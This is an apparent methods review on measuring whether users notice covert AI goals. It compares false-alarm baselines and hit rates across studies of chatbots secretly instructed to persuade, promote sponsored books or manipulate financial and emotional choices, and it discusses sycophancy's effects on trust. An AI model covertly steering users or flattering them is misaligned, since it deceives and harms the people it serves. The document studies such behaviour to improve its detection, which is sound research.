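Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, used an indirect question to check whether participants had noticed a different kind of deception. Volunteers planned a holiday with what they thought was a travel bot, but customer-support workers were typing the replies, a setup known as a wizard-of-Oz study. To find out who had seen through it without hinting at the answer, the team asked participants how they thought the system worked technically. One self-described programmer confidently explained how the bot matched words against a database.

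Two coders read the answers and identified the same 13 people as suspecting a human. Most of them had reacted to a typo or a slow reply. The paper reports a rate of 10.4%, which matches 13 out of the planned minimum of 125 participants. But 140 people remained after the team excluded the 13, which suggests a rate of 13 out of 153, or 8.5%.

Whichever figure is right, it is a hit rate, because the 13 participants correctly suspected a human. The 10.4% is therefore not the background level of suspicion towards chatbots. Measuring false alarms would have required a second group that talked to a real bot. The figure also reflects suspicion about who was writing the replies, and a question about technology would probably not have picked up someone who thought the bot was pushing a particular hotel.

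### Excluding suspicious participants

Khadpe and colleagues reasonably left the 13 out of their analysis, since they wanted to know how people judge something they believe is an AI. But a stealth study measures suspicion, so excluding everyone who reports it would reduce both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to zero.

A less obvious mistake is to exclude people who guessed what the study was about. Suppose each arm has 100 participants, with 30 hits in the covert arm and 12 false alarms in the honest arm. In the honest arm, 10 people guess that the study is about manipulation, and eight of them also suspect the assistant. In the covert arm, the assistant's behaviour reveals the purpose to more people, so 20 guess it, and 18 of those suspect the assistant. After the exclusions, the hit rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%, and the false-alarm rate is 4 out of 90, or 4.4%. The gap shrinks from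 18 points to under 11 because the team removed 18 of the 30 people who had correctly suspected the assistant.

David Chester, a research psychologist interviewed in the Association for Psychological Science article, also points out that some people distrust researchers for reasons unrelated to the study, and that members of groups scientists have exploited have good reason to. Excluding them leaves a more trusting sample and an artificially low baseline. The main analysis should therefore include everyone the software assigned to an arm, and a second analysis can exclude those who guessed the study's purpose.

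Chester argues against using suspicion probes to exclude participants until someone has validated the probes. Researchers running studies of covert AI goals still need to ask about suspicion, but they can test their questions on participants whose assistant disclosed its goal.

### Coding open answers

Coders have to decide whether a remark such as "it seemed keen on the second fund" counts as a report of suspicion. They should not know which arm an answer came from, because they may otherwise read a vague remark as insight in the covert arm and as a mere complaint in the honest one. The team can mix the answers from both arms, remove the labels and replace product names with a neutral placeholder. Coders also need a rule for answers that express suspicion of the study rather than the assistant, such as "I think the researchers were testing me."

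Two people should code every answer independently. Raw agreement between them can mislead when suspicion is rare. If each coder marked 5% of answers at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them (0.05² + 0.95²) by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is about 0 for random coding and 1 for perfect agreement, which Khadpe and colleagues' coders reached. Their task, spotting the claim that a bot is human, is fairly easy. Judging manipulation is harder. When two of the Smith team labelled the tactics in 100 of their assistant's replies, they reached kappas of only 0.35 to 0.49, and a language model agreed with them at 0.11 or less. Salvi and colleagues' two coders agreed more closely on sales tactics, averaging 0.87 after refining the definitions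 over several rounds. Three language models that had to agree unanimously matched the human consensus at 0.88. The Smith and Salvi teams coded what assistants wrote, not what participants suspected, but coding suspicion also calls for practice on a pilot sample and for checking a language model against people before relying on it.

### Cut-offs and fixing the rules in advance

A rating scale produces a hit rate only after the researchers choose a cut-off. Suppose 100 people in each arm rate the statement about steering from 1 to 7, with these invented results:

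| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert arm | 10 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Honest arm | 24 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

If a rating of 5 or more counts as suspicion, the hit rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 16%. Lowering the cut-off to 4 changes them to 60% and 34%, and raising it to 6 changes them to 22% and 6%. The same data could therefore be reported as 60% of people noticing the steering or 78% missing it. Lowering the cut-off from 5 to 4 adds 20 percentage points to the hit rate but also 18 to the false-alarm rate, because similar shares of both arms chose the midpoint. Many people who choose it may have no opinion, so a separate "don't know" option is worth having. Publishing the full distribution of ratings lets readers try other cut-offs and separate people's ability to tell the assistants apart from their readiness to report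 suspicion.

Researchers who choose the cut-off or the instrument after seeing the results can pick whichever supports the conclusion they prefer. They should preregister both by publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should also contain the exact wording and order of the questions, the coding rules and any exclusions. Salvi and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments and listed their departures from the plan.

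Psychology has a poor record of reporting suspicion checks. The Association for Psychological Science article describes a review by Daniel Barrett and colleagues of 1,130 studies published in a leading journal between 2000 and 2022. Three-quarters of the studies used deception, but only 12% reported a suspicion probe, and only 30% of those discussed how they scored it. If a stealth study leaves out its scoring rules, readers cannot tell whether a low false-alarm rate reflects trusting participants or a strict cut-off for counting them as suspicious.

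## Baseline suspicion rates in published studies

Of the studies discussed so far, only two publish a false-alarm rate for something close to an honest assistant. In Salvi and colleagues' study, about 11% of people whose chatbot was not instructed to persuade them reported bias when asked a yes/no question. Sabour and colleagues read open comments about their neutral assistant, and one of 79 participants mentioned signs of influence. The difference probably comes more from how the teams asked than from how the assistants behaved. Fisher and colleagues also used a neutral model and asked about bias, but the main text of their paper does not report the neutral group's answers.

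### Yes/no answers in the bookshop

The bookshop experiment had five groups. One used an ordinary search page and the other four used a chatbot, which ran on one of five models picked at random. Participants answered yes or no to "Did you notice any bias" in the recommendations of the assistant or the search interface. One book in five was sponsored, so people who said yes and then guessed at random which books were favoured would be right 20% of the time.

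| Group | Participants | Reported bias | 95% confidence interval | Identification accuracy among those who reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 402 | 47 (11.7%) | 8.5–14.8% | 24.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 403 | 43 (10.7%) | 7.6–13.7% | 37.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 404 | 90 (22.3%) | 18.2–26.4% | 80.1% |
| Chat with persuasion and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 160 (39.9%) | 35.1–44.7% | 87.3% |
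| Chat with concealed persuasion | 403 | 59 (14.6%) | 11.2–18.1% | 68.0% |

The percentages are the team's estimates, which weight the five models equally, so 160 out of 400 appears as 39.9% rather than 40%.

The first two rows are the baselines. The chat baseline is the closer match for the covert arms (the persuasion group without labels and the concealed-persuasion group). The search baseline is still informative because people accused a search page of bias about as often as they did a chatbot, with no detectable difference between the two.

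The false-alarm rate, the share of people in the two baseline groups who reported any bias, appears only in the paper's supplement. For these groups, the main text gives the accuracy of those who reported bias and a combined detection score that counts everyone else as zero. The combined score was 2.9% for the search page and 3.6% for the chat. Taking 3.6% as the false-alarm rate would understate it by a factor of three.

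The choice of measure also changes how well hidden the concealed persuasion looks. On the combined score, the concealed group was 5.9 percentage points above the chat baseline, which was statistically significant (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). On the yes/no question, it was 4.0 points above, which was not significant (p = 0.43). These results are compatible because concealed persuasion produced few extra reports of bias, if any, but the people who did report bias were much better at naming the sponsored books.

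Even in the labelled group, where the promotion was plainly visible, only 39.9% reported bias. The hit rate of 22.3% is more than half of that.

### Two weaknesses of the bookshop baseline

Neither baseline group used a fully honest shop. The search page showed ten results at a time and put two randomly chosen sponsored books at the top. The chatbot showed five books per query in a carousel, usually with the sponsored one first. Its prompt instructed it to ignore which book was sponsored and to keep the order in which the search tool returned them. The assistant therefore had no hidden goal of its own, but it passed on the ranking of a shop that did.

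This ranking seems to have mattered. People in the baseline chat chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The debriefing then told them about the sponsorship, whereas a fully honest arm would have had none to reveal. After learning of it, 14 of them switched from keeping their book to taking the dollar, and only one switched the other way.

Some of the 43 people who reported bias in that group had noticed real bias. Their accuracy was 37.6% (confidence interval 23.1% to 52.0%), above the 20% expected from random picks. If each of them either knew which books the shop favoured or guessed, about nine knew, though the interval allows for anything from two to 17. Without those nine, the rate of reported bias would be about 8%, which may be nearer to what a shop with a random order would have produced. On the search page, accuracy was close enough to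 20% that everyone who reported bias could have been guessing.

Another mismatch could have lowered the baseline instead. The persuasive chatbots had to write a description or rationale for every book they displayed. The baseline chatbot left this field empty, and the carousel showed the catalogue's descriptions. A chatbot that wrote an honest recommendation for each book would have given people more to be suspicious of, so its false-alarm rate might have been above 10.7%. A better control would write as much as the persuasive versions but recommend whichever book suited the reader.

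The second weakness is that Salvi and colleagues ran the groups in two batches. The two baseline groups and the unlabelled persuasion group ran from 19 to 26 January 2026, and the labelled and concealed groups ran from 9 to 11 February. The researchers randomly assigned participants only within each batch, and the 14.6% in the concealed group has no baseline from its own batch.

The gap was only two weeks, but Salvi and colleagues cite press coverage from early 2026 about adverts coming to ChatGPT. If that news made people warier between January and February, an honest chatbot would have drawn suspicion from more than 10.7% of participants by the time the concealed group took part, and the 14.6% would overstate how many people reacted to the persuasion. A third baseline group in February would have shown whether this happened. The comparison between 22.3% and 10.7% does not have this problem.

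The questionnaire may have raised all five rates. Before shopping, participants rated how far they agreed that AI systems might influence their decisions more than they realised. This suggested the idea of hidden influence to everyone, including those about to use the search page. The item shouldn't affect one group more than another, but a study without it might find a lower baseline.

The study is also too small to show whether some models attract more false alarms than others. The baseline chat had about 80 participants per model and 43 reports of bias in total, or about nine per model, so a large difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

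### Unprompted comments about a neutral adviser

Sabour and colleagues based their suspicion rates on open-ended comments. Each participant discussed either three financial scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or three emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend, and then described their overall impressions. Team members marked any answer that mentioned signs of influence, such as a feeling that the assistant had an ulterior motive.

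The paper gives percentages, but the group sizes in its supplement make it possible to work out how many people they represent:

| Scenarios | Neutral assistant | Manipulative assistant | Manipulative assistant with a list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0 of 40 (0%) | 5 of 38 (13.2%) | 11 of 38 (28.9%) |
| Emotional | 1 of 39 (2.6%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 4 of 41 (9.8%) |

The main text gives 2.5% and 9.7% for two of the emotional groups, but the supplement gives 2.6% and 9.8%. The supplement's figures are correct, since 1 out of 39 is 2.56% and 4 out of 41 is 9.76%.

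The baseline rests on little data. The true rate for the neutral assistant could be well above the observed 0%. If 7% of all users would have written something suspicious about it, a group of 40 would still include none of them about one time in 18 (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055). The emotional baseline reflects a single participant, and one more wary comment from another participant would have doubled it to 5.1%.

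The financial result is fairly convincing despite the small groups. Chance would not easily explain the differences among the three rates (p = 0.001), and most of the evidence comes from the assistant with a list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the differences were well within the range of chance (p = 0.41). However, three or four suspicious comments in a group of about 40 are too few to compare usefully with a single comment, so this result does not show that people found the manipulative assistants as innocent as the neutral one.

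Sabour and colleagues suggest that the influence was more covert in the emotional scenarios, and people's choices lend this some support. Compared with the neutral assistant, the simpler manipulative one raised the share of harmful switches by 33 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 30 in the emotional ones. Its influence was therefore about as strong in both, but fewer people remarked on it in the emotional scenarios. However, people may also be less ready to write about ulterior motives when an assistant is discussing a friendship and has nothing obvious to sell. The neutral groups are too small to show whether that readiness differed between the two kinds of scenario.

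There are two more reasons for caution about the comments. The methods section doesn't report whether the coders knew which assistant each participant had used, or how often the coders agreed. Participants were also acting out a prepared request from an imaginary user. Because they weren't spending their own money or arguing with their own friend, they may have cared less about the adviser's motives and had less reason to write about them.

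### A political experiment with half the comparison

Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model was biased after they had discussed two political topics and a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. The four possible answers ranged from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", with no "unsure" option. In the two biased groups, the team counted "likely yes" and "definitely yes" as correct detection. By that measure, 51 Democrats and 50 Republicans detected the bias, or 54% of each party's participants.

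The team wanted to know whether recognising bias protects people from it, and found no sign that it did. For that analysis they were interested only in misses, meaning people who had a biased model and failed to say so, so they kept everyone in the neutral group regardless of their answers about bias. The main text does not report how many people in that group called the neutral model biased.

The paper warns that only about 54% of people could correctly identify the bias. That figure may be too high, because it counts every "yes" as a real detection. People with no opinion had to lean one way or the other, so a fair number may have chosen "likely yes" about the neutral model too. The 54% is hard to interpret without knowing how many did.

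Participants said only whether the model was biased, so a "yes" counted as correct even from someone who thought the conservative model was too liberal. Asking which way the model leaned would have shown how accurately participants identified the bias, and the neutral group's answers would have shown whether members of each party tended to see a slant toward the other party.

The missing baseline also makes it hard to tell who is better at noticing bias. Among Democrats, women were more likely than men to miss it, and among Republicans, the people who missed it were older on average. Democratic men and younger Republicans may have been better at spotting bias, but they may just as easily have been readier to accuse any model, in which case they would also have accused the neutral one more often.

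The neutral group would be large enough for a useful estimate. The published percentages imply that about 187 of the 299 participants had a biased model, which leaves about 112 with the neutral one. If 30% of them had called it biased, the confidence interval would run from roughly 22% to 39%, which is wide but still distinguishes a modest baseline from one near 54%.

### The rates side by side

The table below lists the published baselines next to the hit rates from the same studies. It also includes two large experiments that had a comparison group but no usable baseline.

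| Study | What the comparison group used | Size of comparison group and whole study | How participants expressed suspicion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, chat | Chatbot with no orders to persuade, sponsored books first | 403 of 2,012 | Yes/no question about bias | 10.7% | 22.3%; 14.6% when concealed |
| Salvi and colleagues, search | Search page, sponsored books first | 402 of 2,012 | Yes/no question about bias | 11.7% | No covert search group |
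| Sabour and colleagues, financial | Assistant told to serve the user | 40 of 233 | Open comments | 0% | 13.2%; 28.9% with tactics |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional | Assistant told to serve the user | 39 of 233 | Open comments | 2.6% | 8.1%; 9.8% with tactics |
| Fisher and colleagues | Neutral model | About 112 of 299 | Four-point question about bias | Not in the main text | 54% |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Slanted information cards, no assistant | About a third of 10,101 | Ratings of the model's qualities | None possible | No suspicion rate |
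| Smith and colleagues | The same manipulative assistant, without warnings | Part of 488 | Ratings and an open question | None possible | No baseline to compare with |

The 61% in Werner and colleagues' Murakami experiment also lacks a baseline. Ratings of satisfaction or quality, which most studies collect, can't replace one. In the bookshop study, which had about 400 people in each group, participants rated their overall experience at 4.16 on a five-point scale in both the baseline chat and the persuasion chat. Yet on a single yes/no question, twice as many people reported bias in the persuasion chat as in the baseline chat.

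Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Ratings of how sound, informative and personalised the advice was did not differ significantly between the assistants. However, 97.5% of participants called the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 78.9% for the one with a list of tactics (p = 0.03). Participants had noticed some difference, but people can find an assistant unhelpful without suspecting it. Even if Akbulut and colleagues had added an honest assistant and it had received a similar average rating for objectivity, that would have been weak evidence that users suspected nothing.

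### Why an average would mislead

The average of the four published rates depends almost entirely on how one calculates it. The simple mean of 11.7%, 10.7%, 0% and 2.6% is about 6.3%. Pooling the participants gives 91 suspicion reports from 884 people, or 10.3%, because the bookshop study supplied nine-tenths of the participants. Neither figure estimates how people would answer any particular question. The simple mean is too low for a yes/no question and too high for open comments.

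Two studies that used the same wording could still have different baselines because their situations differed. The bookshop participants expected to receive the book they chose, and their single shopping session took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. Sabour and colleagues' participants spent about an hour on three imaginary problems, with at least ten turns of conversation for each. They had more time to become suspicious, but less reason to, because nothing real was at stake.

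The participants also differed. Salvi and colleagues recruited American e-book readers who had agreed to take part in deceptive studies, and three-quarters used AI assistants at least a few times a week. Sabour and colleagues recruited partly through WeChat and excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness. Nearly half of their participants took part in Chinese. An average over these two groups does not describe any population a new study is likely to sample.

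The assistants also span several model generations. Sabour and colleagues used GPT-4o, and the bookshop study used five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. People's expectations have probably changed along with the models, particularly since adverts began appearing in chatbots.

Statisticians can combine studies that differ by estimating how much the true rate varies between settings, but this requires a reasonable number of studies. Here there are only two, and they differ in nearly every respect, so no analysis could work out how much the question, the task, the participants and the model each contribute to the gap between 0% and 11%.

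For now, the published rates are most useful for planning. A team asking a yes/no question about a shopping assistant could expect about one false alarm in ten and choose its sample size accordingly. A team relying on open comments should expect very few, and would need an honest arm much larger than 40 people to measure the rate at all. Both teams still need to run their own honest arms, because a published rate could easily be wrong by more than the effect they are trying to detect.

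Existing data could provide more baselines. Fisher and colleagues would only need to count the neutral group's answers to a question they have already asked. Salvi and colleagues plan to release their data on publication, and their questionnaire ended with two optional comment boxes. Coding those comments would show how many people in the baseline groups raised bias in their own words. The yes/no question came first, so this would not be a pure measure of unprompted suspicion, but it would compare the two ways of asking within the same participants, unlike a comparison between the bookshop and Sabour and colleagues' experiment.

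## Why people suspect an assistant with no hidden goal

Some participants arrive with blanket suspicion, meaning they already doubt chatbots and would report suspicion of almost any assistant, whether or not it has a hidden goal. Others start with an open mind and become suspicious because of something the honest assistant does, such as praising every question or naming a brand nobody asked about. Such a habit is a model quirk if it serves no hidden goal.

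A team can reduce quirks by choosing another model or rewriting the prompt, but these changes can't remove blanket suspicion because participants have it before the study begins. Their level of suspicion may vary with the recruitment pool or the month.

### Distrust that people bring with them

People judge an adviser partly by whether they think it is an AI. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 801 people imagined being in a personal dispute and read a reply about it. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and told the others that an AI had. An AI had written all the replies, and the wording did not depend on the label.

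People who thought a human had written the reply rated the adviser's integrity (moral trust) 1.09 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.47) and its competence (performance trust) 0.56 points higher than people who thought an AI had written it. The AI label therefore lowered perceived integrity more than perceived competence. This shows that participants may think less of an assistant's honesty for reasons unrelated to its words, though that isn't the same as accusing it of a hidden goal.

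Surveys of the public are only a rough guide to this starting point. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talked to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from it. Those figures measure use, and people can confide in a chatbot while distrusting the company behind it. Survey questions about trust are usually about AI in general, so the answers can't be converted into a false-alarm rate for a particular assistant.

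Questions asked at the start of an experiment are more useful because the people who answer them go on to use the assistant. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, measured attitudes to AI among 224 Americans before a chat about self-driving cars. The average was 4.19 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.43. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about two-thirds of people scored between 2.8 and 5.6. With that much variation, two recruitment pools could easily start with different levels of distrust.

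Some people also expect chatbots to have commercial motives. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 Americans use a chatbot with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. When asked whether they could tell if a chatbot was advertising, 35% of participants said yes, 35% said no and 30% said it depended. Someone who believes chatbot adverts are undetectable has little reason to be reassured by not seeing any.

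Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment suggests that distrust of this kind can produce much of the baseline false-alarm rate. Users of its search page, which cannot flatter anyone or repeat stock phrases, reported bias about as often as users of the baseline chatbot. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points lower for the chatbot to 3 points higher. The chatbot's quirks therefore probably added few false alarms in that shop. However, the search page and the baseline chatbot both put sponsored books first, and the baseline chatbot wrote less than the persuasive ones, so it had fewer chances to annoy people.

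### How news can change a baseline

One participant in Tang and colleagues' study was certain that the chatbot had instructions to advertise, because "most LLMs do not do that". This was a reasonable argument in 2024, but by early 2026, news that adverts were coming to ChatGPT had given users more reason to expect them in other chatbots.

Suppose 20% of users expect chatbots to carry hidden adverts. If 20% of those users and 5% of everyone else suspect an honest shopping assistant, the false-alarm rate is 8% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%). If news coverage then raises the share of users who expect adverts from 20% to 60%, the false-alarm rate rises to 14% (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5%), even though the assistant has not changed. A team that compared a new covert arm with the old 8% rate would wrongly count the six extra points of distrust as detection.

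News could also lower the baseline. Once people are used to adverts in chatbots, they may stop seeing a brand name as a sign of bias. The direction of the change is hard to predict, so an old baseline can't just be adjusted upwards.

Stories about other quirks could have similar effects. Sun and Wang describe how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model had become too flattering. Someone who has read about this may notice praise they would previously have ignored.

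### When researchers supply the distrust

Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) tested what happens when people expect a chatbot to be manipulative. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend.

Before the chat, each participant read one of three statements about the chatbot. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes the first as presenting it as an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, and the second as presenting it as an AI trained to have empathy. The third warned that it was manipulative and would act nice only to sell a service. The statement people read did not affect which chatbot they used. About half talked to GPT-3, an early generative language model, and the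 rest to ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

Afterwards, participants chose the motive they thought the chatbot had: none, caring, manipulative or malicious, or "other". The chatbots had no hidden goal, so choosing manipulative motives was a false alarm in every group.

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who read the caring statement believed it, as did 79% of those who read the neutral one and 44% of those who read the manipulative one. But the 44% cannot be the share of people who read the manipulative statement and then reported manipulative motives. The paper's supplement lists average ratings for the people who reported each motive. For GPT-3 users who reported manipulation, the average rating on every single question matches a whole number divided by 16, which means there were 16 such users. The same method gives 17 for ELIZA, and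 shows that 99 people across both chatbots read the manipulative statement. Even if all 33 people who reported manipulation had read that statement, they would be only a third of the 99.

Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24%, which does fit the supplement. The 44% may refer to a different answer. If 24% is right, 24 of the 99 warned participants reported manipulation, which leaves nine of the other 211, or about 4%. If the 24% refers only to GPT-3 users, the result is 3% to 4%. One statement read before the chat therefore seems to have raised the false-alarm rate by about 20 percentage points.

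Everyone in the groups with the 4% rate had read that the chatbot was caring or had no motives, so that rate is not an ordinary baseline. People who had read nothing about its motives might have been more suspicious. Even among the warned participants, about three-quarters did not report manipulation. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the warning may have prompted people to form their own opinion instead of accepting what they had read.

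The warning affected trust more widely than suspicion. On a seven-point scale, GPT-3 users rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.13 after the caring statement, 4.59 after the neutral one and 3.81 after the manipulative one. With ELIZA, the statements made no detectable difference, and all three groups rated its trustworthiness at about 2.

Prior beliefs may also change what the assistant writes. Among GPT-3 users who reported manipulation, both the users' messages and the chatbot's replies became more negative during the conversation. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a wary user writes more coldly and the model responds in kind. But the supplement groups people by the motive they reported after the chat, so some may have reported manipulation because the conversation had gone badly. If the feedback loop is real, a distrustful participant can lead an honest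 assistant to respond in ways that make them more suspicious.

### Participants who have agreed to be deceived

Salvi and colleagues admitted only workers who had agreed to deceptive studies, which could affect the baseline in two ways. The agreement reminds people that researchers may mislead them, like a weak version of the manipulative statement. The rule also selects people who are willing to be misled, who may differ from those who refuse. Some may be experienced volunteers who look for the trick in every study, while others may have agreed because deception doesn't bother them and may pay little attention to it.

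We can't infer the size of either effect from the mental health chatbot experiment, because its warning was about the chatbot itself and people read it just before the conversation. The agreement people give when they join a research marketplace is about researchers in general and is easy to forget. Random assignment spreads these volunteers across both arms, so comparisons within the study remain fair, but the false-alarm rate may not apply to ordinary users.

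Tang and colleagues recruited people to assess a chatbot's personality, then disclosed the deception to those who had seen adverts and let them withdraw while keeping their pay. This avoids warning people beforehand but can bias the sample in another way, because the participants most upset about the deception may withdraw their data. The team removed 21 of its 200 recruits for reasons that included withdrawal, poor engagement and finishing too quickly. With ethical approval, researchers could measure the effect of recruitment directly by drawing half of their honest-assistant control group from people who have agreed to deception and half from the general pool.

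### Where flattery raises trust and where it lowers it

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, is better studied than most quirks. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where members of an online forum had agreed that the user was in the wrong, the models still took the user's side 51% of the time. An unmodified model in an honest arm is therefore likely to flatter people.

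Flattery often makes people trust a model more. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In this experiment and a similar one with written scenarios, people trusted the endorsing model's competence 6–8% more and its integrity 6–9% more.

Part of this difference may come from the disapproval. The experiments had no neutral assistant, because the researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) did include an ordinary version of its model, alongside an "objective" persona and two sycophantic ones. Trust in the ordinary version did not differ detectably from trust in the sycophantic personas. The objective persona scored lower on trust (3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version), and participants also found it less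 respectful and satisfying. This suggests that bluntness can lower trust even where extra flattery doesn't raise it.

An honest assistant told to serve the user may become blunter than the covert assistant, and people may distrust it for its bluntness. The team should match the amount of praise and disagreement in both arms, unless flattery is part of the covert strategy it wants to test.

Praise can also make agreement look fake. Sun and Wang randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions adapted to the user's opinion of self-driving cars, stressing only the benefits if the user supported them and only the risks if the user was sceptical. The other two always gave both sides. Within each pair, one version praised the user warmly and the other kept a neutral tone.

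After the chat, participants rated how authentic the assistant seemed. The questions covered whether it felt artificial, seemed insincere or was pretending in order to please its users. The average ratings, out of seven, were as follows:

| Tone | Adapted to the user's opinion | Always gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the assistant seem less authentic when it came with praise and more authentic otherwise. The paper describes the difference with praise as significant, but its standard errors imply that neither difference is clearly distinguishable from chance on its own (z ≈ 1.7 with praise and 1.3 without). There is stronger evidence that the effect of agreement depended on the tone (p = 0.033 for the interaction). The conclusions about trust are even less direct, because they come from a mediation analysis, which estimates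 how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case authenticity.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with written scenarios, where they varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or plain. On the usual reading of their coefficients, endorsement raised moral trust by 0.61 points in the plain style, but warmth reduced this gain by 0.57 points, nearly all of it. The confidence interval for the reduction barely excludes zero. Even so, the two experiments make it plausible that people accept agreement more readily when the assistant is not also effusive.

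*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports the clearest fall in trust. Participants answered three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version designed to agree with whatever they had guessed. Everyone had to consult the model on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. In the standard group, 47 of 50 people used the model and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

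Several features of this experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Carro acknowledges that the flattery was extreme. She also excluded sessions in which the sycophantic model malfunctioned by putting accuracy first, and no equivalent rule could apply to standard ChatGPT. In total, she excluded 70 of 170 participants, either for this reason or because they did not follow instructions.

The sycophantic model also endorsed wrong answers, so participants may have disliked its errors more than its flattery. Carro tried to separate the two effects by showing half of each group the correct answers. Among users of the sycophantic model, self-reported trust fell significantly in the half that saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not in the other half (p = 0.26). This suggests that errors mattered, although a significant result in only one half doesn't prove that the halves differed.

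| Study | What people used the assistant for | Compared with | Effect of sycophancy on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Advice on a personal conflict | A model that disapproved of the user's actions | Raised by 6–9% |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Everyday tasks | An ordinary version of the model | No detectable difference |
| Sun and Wang, neutral tone | Discussing self-driving cars | A neutral assistant that gave both sides | Raised through greater authenticity |
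| Sun and Wang, warm praise | Discussing self-driving cars | A warm assistant that gave both sides | Lowered through less authenticity |
| Carro | Factual questions | Standard ChatGPT | Lowered; 58% relied on it throughout, compared with 94% |

Differences between tasks may explain much of the variation. People discussing a conflict have no correct answer to check against, and many of them want to hear that they behaved well. Constant agreement doesn't help people with a factual question, because they need the model to correct their mistakes. A team studying a shopping or financial assistant should therefore be cautious about applying results from studies of personal advice.

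### Low trust is not the same as suspicion

People can distrust an assistant because they think it is stupid, even if they don't suspect it of having a motive. In the mental health experiment, participants rated GPT-3's trustworthiness at 4.5 out of 7 and ELIZA's at 1.9, averaged over all three statements. Yet 10% of GPT-3 users and 11% of ELIZA users reported that the assistant had manipulative motives. People who thought ELIZA had no motive rated its trustworthiness at 1.88, below the 2.38 that GPT-3 received from users who thought it was manipulative.

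A fall in trust therefore doesn't show that a quirk has raised the false-alarm rate. To show that, researchers need to ask about the assistant's motives, which few studies of sycophancy do. Cheng and colleagues' moral trust scale covers integrity, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured trust and objectivity separately. But someone can give an assistant a low score on any of these measures without believing that it had a purpose of its own.

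Ratings of objectivity come closer to measuring suspicion of bias, and flattery seems to have little effect on them. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), an article about Cheng and colleagues' research, reports that participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, says in the article that users know models flatter people. They may still not recognise flattery in a conversation about themselves.

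When people do notice sycophancy, they often attribute it to something other than a hidden goal. Many of Carro's participants blamed the instructions they had been given or the customised version of the model. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. They rated the two similarly for helpfulness and reliability, and attributed differences in chatbots' answers to the task or to how they had phrased their requests. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 1.3% of the user discussions it examined described sycophancy as causing a trust problem. One user questioned ChatGPT's judgement rather than its motives, complaining of being unable to trust its evaluation.

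The open comments in Sun and Wang's study come closer to real suspicion. Among people whose assistant both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, which is just under half of the group if the four groups were of equal size. The scepticism category includes both people who found the assistant too agreeable and people who thought it disingenuous or manipulative, so only some of the 26 gave what would count as a suspicion report.

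Those who did suspect it may also have been right, because the researchers had instructed the assistant to tailor its arguments to the user's opinion without saying so. An answer such as "it was just trying to please me" would be a hit if the researchers had added flattery as a hidden goal, but a false alarm if the model flattered people without being instructed to. Participants can't tell from the conversation which case applies, and a stealth study needs a rule, set in advance, for coding such answers.

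### Other quirks

The supplement to the mental health study also has ratings of how GPT-3 behaved. People who reported manipulation rated it as more repetitive than people who thought it was caring (6.06 vs. 4.96 out of 7) and were more likely to say it talked nonsense (3.81 vs. 2.40). Repetition and invented facts may make people suspicious, but people who have already decided that a chatbot is manipulative may also rate it worse on everything. The suspicious group had only 16 people, too few to tell whether the suspicion or the poor ratings came first.

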